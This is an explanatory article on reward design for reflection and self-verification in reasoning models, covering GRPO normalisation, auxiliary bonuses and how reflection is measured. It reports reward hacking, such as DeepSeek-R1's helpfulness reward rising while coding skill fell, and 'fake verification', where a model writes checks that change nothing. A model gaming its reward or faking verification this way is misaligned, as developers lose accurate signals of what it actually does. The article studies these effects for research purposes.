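# Reward design for reflection and self-verification in reasoning models

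## How a reward trains a model to reason, and how reflection is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward design is the choice of that scoring rule. The usual rule scores only the final answer. Many open projects add terms that reward tidy formatting, longer working, or passages in which the model reconsiders what it has written. These terms can produce checking that works, more text that looks like checking, or neither.

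### Tokens, base models and checked answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program samples one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until its probabilities fit a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text in the style of its training text and has not been trained to answer questions. When it continues a maths problem with worked steps and then an answer, the steps are its chain of thought.

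Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions with known answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a method in which a rule-based checker compares each output with a reference and returns a number, without a human rater. For mathematics, the checker reads the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box; for programming, it runs the code against test cases. A reward that depends only on this check is called an outcome reward. Zero RL applies RLVR directly to a base model, without first training it on worked reasoning examples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, made zero RL famous in 2025 with strong results in competition mathematics.

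An outcome reward depends on the final answer, not on the chain of thought. If a model writes "let me double-check", repeats its calculation without really testing it and then gives the right answer, the empty check gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Reflection and self-verification therefore need separate definitions. Reflection is text in which a model revisits, questions or revises its earlier reasoning, while self-verification is a check of whether its own step or answer is correct. A model can produce a lot of reflection and still be poor at self-verification. Chen and colleagues use the phrase "fake verification" for apparent checks that have little effect on the final answer.

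### What projects add to the outcome reward

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, surveyed the attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results and sorted their rewards into accuracy, format and length. Counting the terms that other projects have tried, the auxiliary rewards (everything added to the outcome reward) fall into six families:

- Format rewards pay for putting the reasoning and the answer inside required tags or markers.
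- Length rewards pay or charge by the number of tokens, either to draw out the reasoning or to trim it.
- Repetition penalties charge for saying the same thing over and over.
- Language rewards pay for the share of the chain of thought written in the intended language.
- Reflection rewards pay for words or passages that a word list or a judging model counts as reflection.
- Self-verification rewards pay when the model's verdict on its own answer agrees with the automatic checker.

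Each of these is vulnerable to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) documents a clear case in which the reward from a learned model of helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. A tag checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but it checks only the tags.

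### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The algorithm behind DeepSeek's models and most of their imitators is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever assigns probabilities to actions, here the language model choosing its next token. For each question GRPO samples a group of responses and scores them all. It then computes an advantage for each response, which says how much better or worse that response did than its group:

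$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response, and a negative one lowers it. Clipping limits how much a single update can change a probability, and many recipes also penalize drift from a reference copy of the model.

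Suppose a group of four contains two right answers, worth 1 each, and two wrong ones, worth 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If only one answer is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the group's update equals the standard deviation. The update is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

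When every response in a group receives the same outcome reward, the group's advantage is formally 0/0. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that implementations either add a tiny constant to the denominator or skip the group, and that the group produces no update either way.

### When every answer ties

We then add a format bonus of 0.01, a weight most people would call negligible. The table uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses.

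| Group of four | Rewards | Mean | Std | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, no bonus | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All wrong, two earn the bonus | 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All right, two earn the bonus | 1.01, 1.01, 1, 1 | 1.005 | 0.005 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two right, one of each earns the bonus | 1.01, 1, 0.01, 0 | 0.505 | 0.500 | +1.01, +0.99, −0.99, −1.01 |

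In the mixed group the bonus does what its designer presumably intended, shifting an advantage by about 0.02. In the tied groups it is worth 2, a hundred times as much, and it pushes the model as hard as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would. The size of the bonus has dropped out. A bonus of 0.5 or 0.0001 would give the same ±1, since the numerator and the denominator shrink together, until the bonus becomes so small that the constant in the denominator takes over. (Some software divides by the number of responses minus one. Then the figures are ±0.87 and the argument is unchanged.)

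Ties are common. A model that solves a question one time in ten will get all four attempts wrong about 66% of the time. With 16 attempts, this falls to 19%, but for a question the model solves one time in a hundred, it is still 85%. All-wrong groups are most common early in training and on the hardest questions, and all-right groups become more common as the model improves.

The same algebra applies to length penalties. *APR* (2026) studies a penalty on the tokens a model writes after its answer has settled, with a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength. In a group where every answer is correct, β appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving only each response's length relative to the others in the group. β still matters in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. In GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the milder of two settings gave 4.0% higher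 accuracy.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied the wider problem of summing several rewards before normalizing. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, total scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, even though the response scoring 2 met both goals. They also report that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one, whatever weights the designer assigned. Correct formatting, for example, is usually easier than solving the problem.

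It is less clear how much damage this does in a real run. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender trained on fractional rewards, where a hit on an item that one of 40 people had named could receive the same advantage as a hit on an item all 40 had named. One such run diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with length control, trained normally, and the paper describes its result as a worst case. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four choices of normalization and baseline in 80-step runs of a one-billion-parameter model. The averages differed little, ranging from 0.497 to 0.537, but a bias has little time to accumulate in 80 steps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) partly reconciles these results. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference on mathematics with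 clean 0/1 rewards, but it hurt when rewards were noisy and tightly clustered, because the division scaled tiny differences up to order one. Rewards in a tied group with a small bonus are also very tightly clustered.

Several repairs exist, and they do different things:

- DAPO, a GRPO variant, discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, which removes the tied groups outright.
- Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 drop the division by the standard deviation, so that the bonus in the table is worth ±0.005 again. Dr. GRPO's designers also wanted to remove a bias connected with response length. When Liu and colleagues tried the change on a tool-use task, correctness improved as much as before but the format reward failed to converge.
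- GDPO normalizes each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards, where they cannot cancel within the group.
- A conditional reward pays the bonus only when the answer is correct. That silences the all-wrong groups and leaves the all-right ones as they were.
- A threshold skips groups with almost no spread. The one in *StructReward* (2026) is 0.0001, and the example's standard deviation of 0.005 would pass it easily.

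### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The tie effect is specific to GRPO, but under any algorithm an added reward can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward on each lap.

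Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less. The cyclist now pays back on the way out whatever it gained on the way in, and a full circle earns nothing. Any policy that was best before the addition is still best after it. The condition is also necessary, in that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

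A language model's state is the question plus the text so far, its action is the next token, and its episode ends when the response does. The ending matters. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping terms over an episode of $N$ steps. The intermediate potentials cancel in pairs, and what remains is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

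with $U$ the original total reward. The starting potential is the same whatever the model does, so it is harmless. The final one depends on what the model did. In Grześ's example one exit pays 0 and has potential 1,000, while another pays 100 and has potential 10. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, and the learner prefers the worthless exit. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

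This rules out nearly every term in the list of families above. A format bonus, a length penalty or a reward for reflective words is added at the end of the response, where the potential must be zero. Even a proper potential, with zero at the end and no discounting, would have no effect under ordinary GRPO, which uses one total reward per response. Every response in the group starts from the same question, so adding the potential would change every total by the same constant, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. Any shaping term that does affect training in this setup therefore lacks the theorem's guarantee.

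Some recent papers are careful about this. *TACO* (2026) gives its process reward the potential-based form but describes the theorem as a soundness argument rather than a guarantee, because GRPO applies the reward to whole groups and trajectories. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which trajectory is preferred, and that bonuses repeated at every step can favour prolonging the episode. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives a less convincing proof of invariance for a "thinking bonus". In that proof, the potential of the bare question is zero and the shaping sum equals the bonus of the final response, but Grześ requires that remaining term to be zero.

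Even a tiny bonus can make a model less accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the format bonus is 0.01, and the required format lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. Using the format loses 0.005 in expected reward from accuracy but gains 0.01 from the bonus, so the best policy accepts the lower accuracy. Developers sometimes want that trade. DeepSeek-AI kept a language reward that slightly lowered coding scores because it stopped the chain of thought from switching between English and Chinese. A term without a guarantee is not necessarily harmful, but developers have to measure its effect.

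### Four ways to measure reflection

The simplest way to measure reflection is to count reflective words. DeepSeek-AI asked three people to think of such words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". At least two of these, "however" and "but", are ordinary connectives, and a longer argument will contain more of them even if the model reconsiders nothing. A count based on a long list can also depend almost entirely on one word. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used 17 terms, and "wait" alone made up about 97% of the detections in DeepSeek-R1's output.

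*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced where reasoning models get the word "wait". It examined 18 zero-RL runs on base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. One of those models went from 10.8% to 91.4% (the low start partly reflects an awkward prompt) and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place. By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked up the word when fine-tuned on reasoning traces, although their base models did not use it. The fourteenth opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps". A count of "wait" can therefore reflect the text a model learned from more than what the reward taught it, and a flat count does not show that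 nothing improved.

Researchers who distrust word lists often use a second language model to identify reflection. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) did so because base models sometimes ramble off topic and use keywords by accident, and because some reflection contains no keyword. The judging model caught many of these cases but still mislabelled long and complicated responses, which matter most for a reasoning model. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), the judge could mark a shift in reasoning only if it found an explicit cue such as "wait" or "hold on", and the software overruled it when no cue was present. This rule stops the judge from reading shifts into text without a cue, but it also misses every correction the model makes without one. The most worrying result comes from Kou and colleagues, who compared a judging model with human annotators and found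 that it could reverse the trend. If a judge's errors change as the model's style changes, they can create a false difference in a before-and-after comparison, while random errors would only make a real difference harder to detect.

Both methods look at text. A third shows the model a question and an answer it produced, asks whether the answer is right, and scores the verdict against the automatic checker. This comes closest to measuring self-verification as a skill, but the score can mislead. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a model that always approves scores 90%. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in training, so they made each batch contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Comparing a model before and after training is also difficult, because its answers change along with its ability to judge them. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those it still makes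 may be harder to spot. In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues had every model judge solutions from the same outside model, which makes the scores comparable but no longer measures *self*-verification. A verdict given on request also does not show that the model would have checked its answer unprompted, or changed it after checking.

Testing whether reflection helps a model requires intervening on it. *ReflCtrl* (2025) finds a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with reflective steps and weakens it while the model is reasoning. With QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the strongest setting saved 20.9% of the tokens on MATH-500 and lowered accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points, so most of the suppressed reflection contributed little to accuracy. A smaller model lost 3.84 points under the same treatment. Its loss was 6.8 points on questions of medium difficulty,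 though there were only 41 of these, and almost nothing on the hardest questions, most of which it failed anyway. The result also depends on how the change is applied. The main experiment applied it only at the start of each reasoning step, and applying it at every token reduced accuracy much more on one of the smaller models. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from the intervention itself rather than from the loss of reflection, and a model whose accuracy holds steady may still be checking its work in other words.

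Reflection can also be measured by asking a model to reflect and checking whether its answer improves, but a second attempt can improve by luck alone. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead (2025) had eight leading models of the time write scientific test items under fixed rules, criticize their work and try again. The second attempt frequently broke the same rule as the first, and Weatherhead attributes the gains largely to luck, since a new attempt sometimes happens to be valid. A fair comparison would give the model a second attempt without the critique.

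Kou and colleagues' injected-error test avoids much of this. They take the opening steps of a correct solution, make a copy with one arithmetic error, and let the model continue both. Then they record whether a marker such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appears within two sentences. The share of flawed openings that draw a marker is the hit rate, and the share of sound ones that do is the false-alarm rate. From these they compute a standard measure of discrimination,

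$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into units of the normal distribution. A model that writes "wait" after 90% of errors and after 90% of correct steps has a $d'$ of zero, however reflective it sounds. A second number, $c$, records how readily the marker appears at all. In OLMo-3, an openly released model, reinforcement learning moved both: the marker separated errors from correct steps better, and it also went off more freely. The test still misses a model that corrects the error without comment or notices it three sentences later, and it stops at the alarm, before anyone knows whether the model repaired the mistake.

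## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rewarding correct answers and thinking tags

Most later projects set out to copy DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but its reward was simpler than most of theirs. It rewarded a correct final answer and reasoning placed between a pair of tags, with no term for reflection, checking or length. A trillion-parameter run in 2026 used the same reward. DeepSeek-AI first described the run in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which it later revised to accompany a Nature article by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Outside scientists examined the models for the Nature publication, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* called a rarity for an AI company.

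### The recipe

DeepSeek-AI built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It had pretrained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek-AI used a short template to get the base model to answer questions. It describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The user's question follows, and the template ends where the assistant's reply should begin. It contains no instruction to double-check. DeepSeek-AI deliberately kept the template this simple to see what the model would develop without hints about content.

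The reward has two terms with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy term is an ordinary outcome reward of 1 or 0 on maths and multiple-choice questions, and the format term rewards the use of thinking tags. The paper's introduction describes the reward as depending solely on correctness, which is slightly imprecise because the tags counted as much as the answer.

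If the format term is also 1 or 0, a wrong answer in the right tags gets the same reward as a right answer without them. That would matter early in training, while the model is still learning the format. Once every response has the tags, the format term cancels within the group, but an occasional lapse still has a large effect. In a group of 16 wrong answers where one lacks its tags, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26 each, so GRPO slightly reinforces fifteen wrong answers because they have the tags.

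The questions came from mathematics (26,000), programming contests (17,000), bug fixing (8,000), multiple-choice science (22,000) and logic (15,000). DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. On multiple-choice questions, the model can earn the accuracy reward without sound reasoning, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

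At each training step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, which makes 512 responses. A penalty discouraged drift from a reference copy, but DeepSeek-AI replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained recent drift and let the model travel a long way over the whole run. The run lasted 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour that comes to roughly $202,000, not counting the pretraining of the base model. (The company also gives the length as 1.6 passes through the data. That would imply about 208,000 questions, more than twice the 88,000 it lists, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

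One setting changed partway through. Until about step 8,200 a response could have at most 32,768 tokens. After that the limit was 65,536.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

DeepSeek-AI kept the content of the reasoning out of the reward because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model. Its researchers point out that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification. A model that first learned to imitate such solutions might leave out these steps too.

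DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts how good a response is. Its researchers argue that over a long run, the model being trained learns to exploit errors in the reward model's scores. Developers can retrain the reward model, but this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

The same objection applies to process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI's researchers tried one and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to decide whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels could be poor, and human labeling would not scale. They acknowledge that such a model is good at picking the best of several finished responses, but they judged its benefit in training too small to justify the extra computation. They give no figures for the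 attempt, so readers cannot check that judgment.

DeepSeek-AI makes a related argument when comparing GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial response. DeepSeek-AI argues that this prediction becomes especially hard when a model reflects, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has already written. Step rewards have a similar problem. A scorer that marks down a mistaken step does so even if the response later catches the mistake, which makes it poorly suited to encouraging self-correction.

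DeepSeek-AI considers a language model a robust judge when it compares an answer with a known reference, at least for answers of a phrase or a sentence. The model is given the right answer, so a persuasive argument should influence its verdict less. Essays and other open-ended writing have no single reference for comparison.

The best evidence for the worry about learned rewards comes from the later model, DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek-AI also trained to be helpful in general conversation. To do this, DeepSeek-AI built a reward model from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the two responses randomized, and DeepSeek-AI kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset, to prevent the reward model from scoring answers higher just for being long.

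Even so, this reward model led to the reward hacking described earlier. A plot in the Nature supplement shows the reward model's score diverging from accuracy on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, over about 700 steps. In response, DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

This shows that training against a learned score can damage a skill the score does not measure, even after sensible precautions. It is weaker evidence about learned rewards for reasoning. A helpfulness model's scores need not track success at programming, whereas a model trained to spot errors in mathematics is at least trained to judge part of the reasoning itself. DeepSeek-AI may be right that hacking is inevitable with learned rewards for reasoning too, but the plot does not test that claim.

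### Scores and response length

R1-Zero's main result was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US high-school math competition. Its pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while the average human competitor scored 37.8%. This was striking for early 2025, given that the model had seen no worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The January 2025 version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0%, which some later work still uses, including *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) in its reconstruction of the project's history.

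The gains were largest on hard problems. On the MATH dataset, accuracy at the highest difficulty level rose from about 55% to 90%, and at the next level from 78% to 95%. The easier levels reached 90–95% quickly and stayed there.

A majority vote over repeated samples raised the AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. On some problems, R1-Zero's most common answer was right but individual responses still ended on a wrong one, so any self-verification in those responses had failed to catch the error. The scores do not show how many other errors the model did catch.

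Responses also grew steadily longer. DeepSeek-AI attributes the growth to the model learning to use more thinking time, "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". "Solely" is too strong, because the same paper reports that the higher token limit, an external modification, made both accuracy and length jump at step 8,200. The limit cannot account for all of the growth, though, since much of it came before that step.

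The training algorithm may also have contributed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers progressively longer. The original version of GRPO averages each response's update over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens does. It is unclear how much this affected R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and shows no division by length, which could be a real difference or just shorthand.

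In DeepSeek-AI's early experiments with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, responses grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. The company saw substantial gains only after moving to models with at least 32 billion parameters, and it concluded that this kind of training depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

In another of its experiments, however, a small model did gain from the method. After about 10,000 updates, Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. It may have gained because it had already been trained on more mathematics.

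DeepSeek-AI ran the Qwen experiment to address another objection, that R1-Zero might have picked up its reasoning habits from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers written by those models. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have learned from that model's output. The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning improves accuracy without exposure to that output. It doesn't show where R1-Zero's reflective phrases came from, because the reported results are accuracy scores and DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced some reflection before reinforcement learning.

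### The "aha moment" and the reflective words

The most famous output from the run is a response by an intermediate version of R1-Zero to an algebra problem. For $a > 1$, the problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and arrives at

$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$$

After some omitted text, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the beginning. DeepSeek-AI's researchers called it an aha moment for themselves as well, and many readers took the passage to show a model discovering how to check its work.

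The printed excerpt shows less than its reputation suggests. The algebra before the "wait" is correct, and the useful next step would be to factor the equation into $(x^2 - x - a)(x^2 + x + 1 - a) = 0$ and discard the roots that squaring introduced. Instead, the model starts over, squares both sides, and isolates the inner root again. The excerpt ends as the model considers squaring a second time. The omitted text may contain a mistake that the model noticed, and the rest of the response may contain a correct solution, but in the printed text the model identifies no error and reaches no answer. By the definitions used earlier, this is clearly reflection, but the excerpt doesn't show whether it is successful self-verification.

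DeepSeek-AI also counted how often its ten reflective words appeared during training and found that the total rose five- to sevenfold. But "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI calls this spike the aha moment and describes it as clear evidence that the model was developing new ways to reason.

The counts support a weaker claim, because the plots in the Nature supplement show raw totals that are not adjusted for the amount of text. Responses six times as long could raise the total sixfold with no change in how often the model reconsidered anything. The axis runs to 14,000 for all ten words and to 1,400 for "wait", which suggests that "wait" made up only a small part of the overall rise, assuming both plots cover the same responses.

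Growing length is a poorer explanation for "wait" itself, because the word went from almost never appearing to appearing often, a faster rise than that of the text around it. But its spike coincides with the doubling of the token limit at about step 8,200. The new limit gave the model room for more words of every kind. It also made long, self-interrupting responses more likely to earn the accuracy reward, although the reward function had not changed. Before the change, a response that reached 32,768 tokens without an answer was cut off and could not earn that reward. Afterwards, the same attempt could continue, start over and still earn it if it ended correctly.

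The model occasionally used "wait" between steps 4,000 and 7,000, before the limit changed, so the new limit did not introduce the word. It may have made the word more frequent, or that increase may have been about to happen anyway. The paper dates the increase to "after step 8,000", which is too imprecise to show whether it began before or after the limit changed. A second run with the limit held constant would help, as would a plot of "wait" per thousand tokens, but the paper includes neither.

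R1-Zero wrote many more reflective words by the end of this training, even though it was shown no examples of reflection and got no reward for using those words. A reflection bonus is therefore unnecessary for getting reflective text, at least from a very large model that already has some tendency to produce it. The counts don't show whether the reflection was useful, because they don't record whether a "wait" followed a real mistake, whether the model then fixed it, or whether the answer would have been wrong without it. Accuracy can also rise sharply while "wait" stays rare, as it did in the zero-RL runs that Kou and colleagues examined.

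### The language reward in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese in a single response. Training did not discourage this switching, since a correct answer received the same reward in either language or in a mixture. DeepSeek-AI built DeepSeek-R1 to fix these problems and to make the model more useful outside mathematics and programming.

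R1's training began with a few thousand "cold-start" examples. Researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-AI preferred first-person examples that included reflection and verification. R1 writes "I" much more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek-AI cautions that R1's vivid style mainly reflects the company's engineering and could lead users to trust the model too much. R1's expressions of doubt are therefore poor evidence of what an outcome reward produces on its own.

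Reinforcement learning followed, with a language reward added directly to the rest:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}$$

Because the reward is a proportion, longer responses don't earn more of it. It also doesn't depend on what the words mean, so an empty check in English scores as well as a real one. Like the small format bonus, it can have a large effect when the other rewards in a group are tied. If all 16 responses to an English question are correct and properly tagged, and half of them contain 1% Chinese words while the rest contain none, the responses with Chinese words get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1.

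DeepSeek-AI tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had fine-tuned on R1's output, training it for about 5,000 steps with and without the reward. The share of words in the right language stayed stable with the reward and gradually declined without it. Mathematics scores were similar, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The lower coding scores might mean that switching languages helps a model reason, or just that training for a second goal interferes with training for the first. The difference might also be partly chance, since there is only one curve for each setting. The experiment did not examine reflection, and a small model that had already learned from R1's polished text may not respond as R1-Zero would have.

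The scores at successive stages show how much else changed between R1-Zero and R1. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | GPQA Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| After the cold-start examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
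| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 1687 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 2029 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

Training on the cold-start examples made the model far better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by almost 19 points. DeepSeek-AI attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start dataset. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The final model was much better at programming, but R1-Zero remained ahead on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 88.1% to the final model's 78.8%. R1-Zero's lead on these benchmarks fits DeepSeek-AI's suspicion that human reasoning patterns can limit a model, but it isn't a proper test of that idea because the two models also differed in their data, rewards and length of training.

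## What base models do before any reward

R1-Zero wrote more reflective words as training went on, but it may not have learned to reflect from its reward. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text, some of which presumably showed people checking their sums and changing their minds. To know what the reward added, researchers need to know what the base model did without it. A group at Sea AI Lab in Singapore began studying this within weeks of R1-Zero's release.

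### Reflection before training

For *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Rho and Llama families 500 questions from the MATH training set, spread evenly over its five difficulty levels. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures (the temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens). The team searched the 40,000 responses from each model for phrases that signal reflection, such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because base models sometimes write it while rambling.

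The Qwen models reflected the most. DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math also reflected, though the phrases each used most were different, and reflection was more common at higher temperatures. Llama-3.1-8B produced none. Liu, Chen and colleagues concluded that the "aha moment" appears at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning.

None of these was the model DeepSeek had used, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In March 2025 the same group tested it on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and published the results in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They combined a short keyword list with a judging model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out each method's false alarms. The keyword search wrongly flagged a response that planned to increase a number "and check again", which described a loop. The judge wrongly flagged one that tried 496, found that it wasn't a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492.

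DeepSeek-V3-Base did reflect, and the paper describes "a decent amount of self-reflections" but plots the frequencies without listing them. The plot counts a question if any of the eight responses to it contains reflection, which makes the behaviour look more common than it is. If 5% of responses contained reflection, about 34% of questions would count. The March keyword search also found Llama models frequently writing "think again", although the February study found no reflective phrases from Llama-3.1-8B. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

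Not all of the printed examples show reflection. In one, DeepSeek-V3-Base is counting the elements in the first rows of Pascal's triangle. It stops mid-calculation, writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and produces a formula that simplifies to the correct answer, $n(n+1)/2$. The keyword list contains neither "wait" nor "try again", so the search would have missed this passage. In another example, the model writes "Aha!" when it notices a trigonometric identity and continues. This expresses enthusiasm but doesn't meet the definition of reflection used here, because the model doesn't revisit anything.

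DeepSeek-V3-Base is a better test case than the Qwen models, because models called "base" differ in how much they already behave like chat models. When given a question with no template, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time, as a chat model would, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the models tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 without a template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's template. The Sea AI Lab group suspects that Qwen's developers pretrained it on questions joined to their answers. A zero-RL run that starts from Qwen with the wrong template can therefore show a very large gain by recovering an ability that the template had disrupted. DeepSeek-V3-Base is not a pure base model either, because its pretraining data included answers generated by OpenAI's models.

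Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models reasoning that led to a wrong answer and measured whether they could still solve the task. It found reflection throughout pretraining, including in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 checkpoint trained on 4.8 trillion tokens. *From Emergence to Control* found reflection in only 0.6% of a small Qwen base model's responses to MATH-500. When the study gave the base model the opening of a reasoning model's solution, cut off just before the reasoning model wrote "wait", the rate rose to 18.6%. The base model could evidently reflect after such an opening, but it rarely produced one on its own.

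### Superficial self-reflection

Base models often reflect badly. Liu and colleagues found that in some responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reflection confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one. In others, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one (in one case by adding a false solution, $x = 4$, to the correct $x = 12$) or kept rechecking without settling on an answer. They called these last two patterns superficial self-reflection. The label is narrower than Chen and colleagues' "fake verification", which also covers empty checks that happen to confirm a right answer.

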